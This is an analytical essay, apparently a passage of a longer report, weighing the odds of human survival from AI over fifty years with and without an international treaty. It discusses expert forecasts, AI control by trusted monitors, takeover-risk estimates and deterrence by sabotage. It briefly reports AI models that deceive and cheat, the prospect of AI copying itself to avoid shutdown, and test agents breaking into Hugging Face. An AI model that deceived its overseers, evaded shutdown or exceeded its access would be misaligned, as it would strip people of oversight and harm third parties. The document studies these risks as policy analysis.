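An international AI deal may not last even ten years. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone who appears to have helped write the scenario puts the chance that its deal dissolves or becomes much weaker by 2040 at about 50%. The deal starts in 2029, so if that rate held, it would have about a 4% chance of avoiding both outcomes for fifty years. Such an agreement might last long enough for a single transition, but it would be poor protection against a constant risk.

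Some readers of the scenario want a much longer pause. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one argues for a halt of more than 25 years. Another suggests that people may be further from knowing how to make AI safe than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. If so, a ten-year pause would leave most of the transition risk in place.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

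The most careful attempt to quantify the danger is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events a year or two ahead. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Because nobody could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, the organisers rewarded participants on the distant questions for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

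Extinction here meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. The medians for extinction caused by AI come from 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters, and Rose Hadshar gives them in a summary that she wrote with the institute:

| AI causes human extinction by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Spreading the risk evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 gives a fifty-year risk of about 1.9% by the experts' estimates and 0.24% by the superforecasters'. Neither group expected an even spread, though. The experts' figures imply a yearly risk of about 0.05% between 2030 and 2050 and a little less afterwards, while the superforecasters' imply a yearly risk nearly five times higher after 2050 than in the twenty years before. Accounting for this by drawing straight lines between the forecast dates barely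 changes the totals, which become about 2.1% and 0.21% by the end of 2076.

The tournament ended just before ChatGPT came out, which is a better reason to doubt that the risk is spread evenly over the century. If advanced AI arrives earlier than the participants expected, more of the century's risk falls within the next fifty years. Even if all of it falls in that period, the median expert would still give humanity a 97% chance of surviving AI. The median forecasts for extinction from any cause by 2100 were 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

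These small risks are still a serious danger. Globaia's *How It Could Go* converts the experts' forecast for AI into a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,500, and the superforecasters' into about 1 in 20,000. It compares these with the yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 that people tolerate for a single dam, whose failure would be a local disaster.

The tournament has some weaknesses as a measure of expert opinion. According to Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, said he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He saw only part of the tournament, but its group of 29 AI experts was small in any case. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective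 altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

### Why the two sides did not converge

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with people chosen because they disagreed. The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting. The question was a little broader this time, with existential catastrophe defined as either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years.

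The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement was not a simple misunderstanding. Both sides also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

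They disagreed much more about what would happen next. The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, for better or worse. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned had in mind the many large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

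The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. These estimates are close, so much of the dispute is about timing. The sceptics expect most of the danger to come after 2076, which would give states a long time to build international controls, while the concerned think the worst may come within the next few decades.

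The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would narrow the gap between their views. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

### What the tournament's record shows so far

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The participants had badly underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

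The tournament's follow-up survey gives some idea of how much the forecasters would raise their extinction estimates if they expected faster AI progress. The organisers asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered then raised their median extinction risk by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Those are large increases, but both groups would still expect humanity to survive.

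We cannot infer from the error about AI progress whether powerful AI would kill everyone. A forecaster who misjudged how soon AI would win a mathematics medal could still be right that killing every human is hard. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimate of existential risk.

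People who were good at guessing other participants' forecasts gave lower risks. Among the best-scoring fifth, the median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24% for experts and 0.088% for superforecasters. This is weak evidence, because the expert figure comes from five people. The superforecasters are also a small social group who often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may have scored well because they already knew one another's views.

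### Surveys of researchers and newer panels

Surveys of AI researchers include more people than the tournament, but participants spend much less time on each question. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others surveyed 2,778 researchers. They asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is roughly what "existential catastrophe" means. The 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

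The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Someone who thinks these researchers are all equally likely to be right should use the mean, while the median is only the middle researcher's answer. In the next round of the survey, which 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024, the median had doubled to 10%, according to Globaia. The question set no date, so these answers can't be converted into odds for fifty years. If the whole 10% risk fell before 2076, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving until then.

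The answers depend heavily on who is asked and how. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper on an audience at Harvard University, reports a mean of 50.5% for almost the same question before the event, but people worried about AI are more likely to attend an event about it. Wording can matter even more. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, people estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the choice of format would affect the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

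*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a November 2026 paper, reports the result of asking 241 language models the survey question. The models were probably trained on published expert surveys, so their answers add very little evidence.

The newest panel comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. It asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Humanity would survive most such events. The experts gave separate forecasts for slow AI progress, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks:

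| Median expert's chance of the catastrophe by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. The panels had different members, but their forecasts don't suggest that experts have become much more pessimistic.

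In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trajectories. These estimates are hard to reconcile with a 1% chance by 2030 even under rapid progress, unless the experts meant much smaller disasters.

Some people who work on AI safety are far more worried. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", as Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The estimate was his own, not Anthropic's, and he considered the risk from current models low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

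Humanity's chance of surviving fifty years depends heavily on whether the risk in Hubinger's estimate recurs. If a 10% risk per decade continued for fifty years, the chance of survival would be about 59%. If the 10% risk came from a single transition and was followed by a risk of 0.1% a year, it would be about 86%. Both figures are upper limits because he said "more than 10%". His estimate covers only ten years and doesn't indicate which pattern he expects afterwards.

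Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the current race continues, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His estimate is much closer to the necessity claim than the median answer in any of the surveys of researchers. But "more likely than not" is weaker than "very probably", and losing control does not always mean extinction or permanent disempowerment.

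### The odds with and without a regime

No panel or tournament seems to have published separate forecasts of the odds with and without an international regime. The forecasts above reflect whatever regulation each person expected. In the institute's follow-up project, for example, six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to the risk.

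Ordinary forecasts can still set a limit on the risk without a regime. Let *q* be the chance that states create an effective regime, *R* the risk of catastrophe if they do, and *N* the risk if they do not. The overall risk is then

*U* = *qR* + (1 − *q*)*N*.

Since *R* cannot be less than zero, *N* cannot be more than *U*/(1 − *q*). Suppose "very probably" means at least 90%. Then someone who puts the overall risk at 10% can accept the necessity claim only if they think an effective regime is at least 89% likely. At an overall risk of 20%, the median concerned participant's estimate, the minimum is 78%. Few people can be that confident about a treaty that no government has yet agreed to negotiate, so most people who give forecasts like these must reject the necessity claim to be consistent.

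Someone who puts the overall risk at 10% may still want an international control regime. If they put the chance of a regime at 20% and the risk with one at 3%, the formula implies a risk of about 12% without one, roughly four times as high.

The 2026 panel's forecast of the risk by 2100 falls from 10% with rapid progress to 2% with slow progress, but this difference can't replace the missing comparison because it doesn't measure the effect of a treaty. A treaty might slow AI down, but progress could also be slow because AI turned out to be harder to build than people expected. A world where AI is hard to build is probably safer than one where anybody who breaks a treaty could build it quickly.

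The closest thing to a direct comparison is one researcher's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover under five levels of political will (Greenblatt, 2025, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*). He put the risk at 7% with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort.

The gap of 68 percentage points overstates what a treaty would do, because a world without one could still have more than the bare minimum of safety work. In one of Greenblatt's other plans, the US government secures one to three years for this work. In another, the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months for it. A treaty should be compared with the likely mix of these other plans.

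His worst case still leaves a one-in-four chance of avoiding a takeover. On these figures, international cooperation could matter enormously, but catastrophe would be less than 90% likely even with almost no safety effort. The figures are one person's judgement, and an informed pessimist could reasonably choose higher estimates of the risk. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter puts the chance of extinction or a lasting loss of human control at 98% if the leading companies carry on much as they are. That estimate would satisfy the necessity claim, but the commenter thinks regulating the research while letting it continue would do little to lower the risk, and wants to stop it altogether.

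A panel could test this by describing a specific treaty and asking for the odds that humanity survives until 2076 with and without it. Both cases would assume the same governments and the same progress in AI up to the day of signing.

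## Ways humanity might survive without a treaty

If "very probably" again means at least 90%, the necessity claim is false when the routes to survival without an international regime together have more than a 10% chance of working. Developers might learn to make AI safe, or one careful country might stay ahead of the rest. Rivals might deter one another with threats of sabotage. National laws and company promises might be enough, or society might adapt to AI as it has to other technologies.

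### Making AI controllable in time

The most direct route is to solve the technical problem of making AI safe, if it can be solved. Alignment research tries to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A related approach, AI control, tries to prevent the system from doing harm even if alignment has failed. For example, a developer can have a trusted weaker model review everything a stronger model does and pass suspicious actions to a human.

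Amodei is one of the more optimistic people running an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he argues that the odds of disaster from building AI depend on how carefully a company trains its models, how well it can look inside them and whether it holds them back when something looks wrong. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), explains why he now wants more time for this work. Slowing down made little sense to him in 2023 because the models were too simple to teach researchers much. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

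AI could also do much of the safety research. If it speeds up safety work as much as it speeds up everything else, safety might keep pace with capabilities. But a company would then be relying on systems it does not fully trust when judging whether their successors are safe. A computer can check a mathematical proof no matter who wrote it, but nobody has an equivalent test for a model's goals.

Safe methods can protect humanity for fifty years only if they are found before anyone builds superintelligence and everyone who builds it uses them. The second condition is hard to meet. If ten projects each had a 99% chance of building it safely, and their failures were independent, the chance that all ten would succeed would be about 90%. With a hundred projects, it would be about 37%. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the online magazine Persuasion that even if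 one brilliant scientist found a solution, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it.

A good reply to Miotti is that a developer that loses control of a superintelligence would be among its first victims, whereas a factory that pollutes a river harms mostly other people. If the safe method added little time or expense, companies and governments would have selfish reasons to use it. The first safe systems could also help defend people against later unsafe ones, as Amodei expects. The safety of the hundredth project would then matter much less than that of the first few. But if safety takes a lot of time, developers in a race would again be tempted to cut corners.

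Nobody knows how long it will take to learn how to make advanced AI safe. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that a mature understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them "could easily take decades". He recommended that companies try out rough safety practices early and improve them as they learn. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project writes that he does not think people are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

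The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei says Anthropic can build AI safely but does not explain why he believes it. The criticism is fair, and optimists have not shown that success is likely. But to establish that humanity needs a treaty to survive, pessimists would have to show that developers are very unlikely to learn to build AI safely in time, and they have not done so.

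Even if this succeeded, an AI that does exactly what its owner wants would still be dangerous in the hands of a would-be dictator. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, names this as the second way AI could go badly, after loss of control, according to Business Today's *'No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'*. He fears that a person, company or country with an extraordinarily powerful AI could impose its worldview on everyone else.

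### Keeping a lead and using it carefully

One country, or a group of allies, could stay far enough ahead of its rivals to have time to be careful. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2025 that if the United States and China were evenly matched at every stage, there would be "basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing on. In his September 2026 essay, quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, he says democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible, to give them "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". Anthropic argued for a lead of 12 to 24 months in its May 2026 paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*.

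The racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman shows how much safety a lead can buy. Suppose both teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between them. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which means that the leader can afford a safety level of

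*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The lead and the cost of safety are in the same units here, so they can be converted into months. Suppose that complete safety would take either two or five years of extra work, and that doing part of the work gives a proportional part of the safety. The risk that the leader's AI causes a disaster is then:

| Length of lead | Two years of work, *e* = 1 | Two years of work, *e* = 0.5 | Five years of work, *e* = 1 | Five years of work, *e* = 0.5 |
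|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 71% | 42% | 88% | 77% |
| 13 months | 46% | 0% | 78% | 57% |
| 24 months | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |

These illustrations are not forecasts, but they show why people who agree about the length of the lead can disagree about the strategy. If Amodei is right that a year or two of safety work would be enough, a realistic lead could remove much of the danger. If safety needs many years, as Lifland thinks, even the lead Anthropic hopes for is too short. Lifland concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary to make the risk very small.

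The United States might be able to slow down without losing much of its lead over China, because Chinese progress in AI depends partly on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese companies benefit from following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, buy datasets and training environments once these have become cheaper, and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

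An American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with less to copy. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on the computation that American companies use would shrink their lead, though ChinaTalk doubts they would lose all of it. This is a good answer to the common fear that any American slowdown would let China win. It doesn't address Lifland's objection, because even if a slowdown preserves a lead of about a year, that is too little time if safety takes five years.

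Over fifty years the strategy looks much weaker. The United States will hold thirteen presidential elections by December 2076, and a careful government would have to win every one held before safe superintelligence arrives. The United States would also have to keep its rivals from catching up. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that China can rent advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres and can restrict exports of the rare earths that American weapons need. The American AI boom also depends on many Chinese components.

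Another problem is that measures to extend a lead could also increase enmity, as China's reaction to the September essay showed. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the formula above, safety depends on the lead divided by enmity, so measures that double both leave safety unchanged.

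The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that treating AI as a winner-takes-all contest raises the risk of a conflict between the United States and China, possibly over Taiwan.

Supporters of the strategy answer that a lead makes cooperation easier. Noahpinion, a blog on economics and politics, argues that China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if American AI is comfortably ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to threaten to throttle trade until both sides accept limits. Both could be right, since China might well agree to share safety methods while it is behind but refuse to promise to stay behind.

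Amodei presents the lead as a way to gain time for alignment research and diplomacy, not as a substitute for cooperation. His plan ends with democratic and authoritarian governments trying to coordinate, and he writes that global pacing "will require cooperation with China".

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rivals may be able to restrain one another even without trust. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

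Suppose one state races to build superintelligence. If it succeeds, it may be able to dominate every other state, or it may lose control of the system, in which case everyone may die. Its rivals have a strong reason to stop it in either case, and data centres are large, fragile targets. A state that expects rivals to wreck its project has little to gain by starting it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

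The threats would escalate in steps. Rivals would first spy on the project, then might secretly sabotage it, for instance by planting faults that spoil a training run. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centres or their power supplies with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, missiles. To keep this stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states make these steps clear to one another, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection of their projects.

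Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the threat works only if rivals can see what they are supposed to stop. Satellites can detect a big data centre but not a better algorithm that gets much more out of the same chips. A state may therefore miss a breakthrough and act too late, or mistakenly believe a rival has made one and attack for no reason.

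It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. One candidate is the point at which AI takes over AI research and improves itself with little human help. MIRI's David Abecassis argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs clearer red lines than the proposal offers, set early enough for sabotage to work. Events since then have strengthened his point. Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum, from AI that helps write routine code to AI that builds its successor alone. Companies have been moving along that spectrum for years without crossing an obvious line.

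An attack could also start the war it was meant to prevent, a danger that the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under mutual assured destruction, a state strikes only if it is attacked, but MAIM would require it to strike first, in peacetime, at a rival that may have nuclear weapons. It would have to act on intelligence reports about a computer program. A government might reasonably doubt that its rival would take that risk, in which case the threat would not deter it.

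In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to the critics that deterrence can exist whether or not states like it, and that states are unlikely to stand by while a rival builds something that could destroy them. They add that vague red lines can also deter, because a cautious government will avoid anything that might cross them. This is plausible for a few tense years, but over fifty years, a 1% yearly chance of a mistaken attack would make at least one about 39% likely. Most such attacks would not end humanity, but each could turn into a larger war.

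Algorithmic progress would also make detection harder over time. MAIM could delay a reckless project, which might be very valuable, but it does nothing to make the eventual superintelligence safe. To reduce instability, the MAIM proposal recommends clear rules and inspections, which are much of what a treaty would contain.

### National law and company promises

AI companies could restrain themselves, or their own governments could restrain them. Amodei's September plan for "pacing the frontier" starts with such restraint. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, roughly what an employee has, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle.

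His November essay proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to tests and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that was too dangerous. A "speed limit" would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

Lifland has estimated how much time these measures would buy. The median results of his group's model are:

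| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic has also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. All these numbers are very uncertain, but they suggest that the current proposals would gain weeks or months, while Amodei's case for pacing depends on gaining a year or two.

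OpenAI wants limits based on what a model can do. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass common thresholds until they can better understand and monitor their models. He suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of four is equivalent, on average, to choosing among four equally likely continuations, so a lower score is better. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply.

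Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later backed the idea. They also pointed out that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The pause had a commercial cost, so it is better evidence of restraint than a promise. However, the proposed measure could backfire, because a company that publishes its perplexity scores shows rivals how close they are, and in the racing model this knowledge can make everyone less careful.

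The US government has so far preferred promises to laws. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which here means AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of protection:

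- controls inside the company that watch what models can do and whether they are aligned
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The first deadlines have not yet passed. On 3 December the White House said that the companies would set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

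The accord has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its text suggests that it may make sense to turn the recommendations into law later, as Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Under such an arrangement, an auditor can find a problem, but nobody can make the company fix it. Mowshowitz says evaluators are also not getting the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

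AI companies' earlier promises to the White House became uncertain after one election, which is a discouraging precedent for relying on such promises for fifty years. In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on testing and security. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 signatories whether they would keep them, and only some explicitly said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. That does not prove that the others stopped, and the commitments had encouraged some progress on testing.

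Commercial pressure adds to the danger. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes how Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max aircraft, which led to many deaths. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes Amodei's admission that competition can make AI more dangerous. But Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down.

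A proper national law could answer most of these complaints. It could apply to every company in the country, punish those that broke it and stay in force when a company's management changed. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

But American law doesn't bind a Chinese company that trains a model in China for Chinese customers, and neither does the accord, whose signatories are all American. A law can impose conditions on foreign companies that want to sell in the United States, and delayed American releases would leave Chinese developers with less to copy. Both would help indirectly, but a government that wanted superintelligence for its own army could ignore the sales conditions, and the delays would only slow it down.

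Other countries could pass similar laws for their own reasons. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "AI safety in parallel". The United States and China would both keep developing AI, but each would reduce the risks because it believed its own security required it, whatever the other did. Chinese leaders have some reason to do so. CBS News reports that President Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" of AI in June 2026.

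Parallel safety needs no treaty, inspectors or trust. It is most promising for dangers that hurt the careless country first, such as an agent that breaks into its developer's own systems. When caution means giving up an advantage, it is less promising, because each country would want to know that the other was giving something up too.

### Treating AI as a normal technology

All these routes assume that superintelligence could arrive suddenly and overpower people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that assumption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly but over decades.

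"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners first had to redesign the buildings around it. In dangerous fields such as medicine, rules and caution slow adoption further. So even if AI gets much better in the laboratory every few months, society would have time to notice problems and respond.

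Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between intelligence and power. A very capable system can do little harm if people give it few permissions, monitor it and can shut it off. Engineers have long used such methods to control other machines, and the methods do not require perfectly aligning a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing share of human work.

They prefer a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm that nobody can fully predict. If criminals use AI to write convincing phishing emails, for example, better email filters may help more than trying to make every model refuse, because a harmful request often looks the same as an innocent one. Defenders can also use the same models as hackers to find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

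They therefore oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands. They argue that as training gets cheaper, more people will be able to build a given model, so governments would need ever more intrusive controls and the cooperation of nearly every country. The policy could also make society more fragile. If everyone depends on a few models, one flaw can affect everyone at once, and the few companies that own the models gain a great deal of power. Defenders without access to the best models would also be worse off.

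This is a serious argument against a treaty that restricts ordinary AI forever, but it is weaker against a temporary ban on superintelligence alone. Such a ban would leave thousands of existing models in use, so it need not make society depend on a few. And if the first uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, having many other models would not protect society.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. Later that year they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if somebody developed and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that a secret explosion in AI capabilities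 would be bad. The two sides disagree mainly about whether such AI is coming soon, and much less about what it could do.

The incidents of summer 2026 showed a gap in this argument. Slow adoption protects hospitals and banks from AI systems they have not yet bought, but an AI system can do harm before anyone adopts it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. AI companies also already use their own systems to help with AI research, and few outside rules slow that work.

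Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the break-in resulted from poor ordinary security, that people stopped it, and that it did little damage. Better isolation and monitoring would have helped a great deal, and so would greater openness. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* asks frontier companies to publish information about how far they have automated their own research, so that outsiders can anticipate problems.

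MIRI is more pessimistic, because it thinks attack may outpace defence. Defenders have to protect everything that matters, since an attacker needs only one weakness, and repairs take time to reach everyone. Scientists published the Covid virus's genome in January 2020, but regulators in Britain and the United States did not authorise a vaccine until that December. If AI let someone release several new diseases at once, eleven months would be far too long.

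However, some defences can be prepared before an attack. Governments can stockpile good masks and clean the air in buildings without knowing which disease is coming, and engineers can keep a power station off the internet whatever the next computer virus does. Humanity could survive even a terrible pandemic if these defences left enough people alive to rebuild. MIRI's argument is stronger when the attacker is a superintelligence that can invent new weapons and respond to each defence.

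Resilience can work for fifty years if AI spreads gradually and no failure is too severe for people to learn from. It is the easiest route for one country to take alone, because a government can buy masks, for example, without a rival's agreement. It would probably not be enough as the only protection against a hostile superintelligence.

### Which routes could replace a treaty

Only alignment and adaptation could replace international control for decades. A lead over rivals, threats of sabotage and national limits on AI mostly delay superintelligence or make a careful developer more likely to build it first. They help only if people use the extra time well.

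| Route | What it could achieve | What it needs from rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment succeeds in time | Removes most of the risk of losing control | They use safe methods for their own good |
| A careful leader | Buys months, or perhaps a few years | They stay behind and do not start a war |
| Threatened sabotage | Delays the most reckless projects | They recognise the same red lines |
| National law and company limits | Buys weeks or months under current proposals | They show similar restraint, or are too far behind to matter |
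| Adaptation and resilience | Protects against misuse and failures that people can survive | Little, if AI spreads gradually |

Threatened sabotage and parallel safety depend on tacit cooperation, in which each state adjusts to what it expects the others to do without signing anything. This makes it harder to say whether survival requires international control, because an international regime can be voluntary. If two rivals accepted the same red lines and let each other inspect their data centres, they would have created such a regime, even if they called it deterrence. Parallel safety without shared rules or checks would not count as one.

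The necessity claim therefore depends mainly on two probabilities. Let *w* be the chance that AI remains normal enough for people to adapt to it until 2076, and *a* the chance that developers make it safe in time if it does not. Ignoring other catastrophes, the chance of surviving without a regime is at least

*w* + (1 − *w*)*a*.

The necessity claim is true only if the total chance of surviving without a treaty is no more than 10%. Someone who gives Narayanan and Kapoor's view a 5% chance of being right for the next fifty years can therefore accept the claim only if they give alignment no more than about a 5% chance of success. If they give that view a 20% chance, they have to reject the claim even if they think alignment is hopeless.

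## Controlling chips and large training runs

Most plans for an international regime start with computer chips, because inspectors can count them, whereas a better algorithm is small enough to send by email. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep about 23,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for 100 days, if each ran at half its top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the 2025 price the chips would cost about $700 million. They would draw around 30 megawatts, enough for some 30,000 American homes, and the largest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

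### The supply chain

Once a company such as Nvidia has designed an AI chip, TSMC prints the circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, then joins each processor to stacks of very fast memory. Other companies build the finished chips into servers and install them in data centres. At several of these steps, a few companies do nearly all the work:

| Step | Main companies | What a regime could do there |
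|---|---|---|
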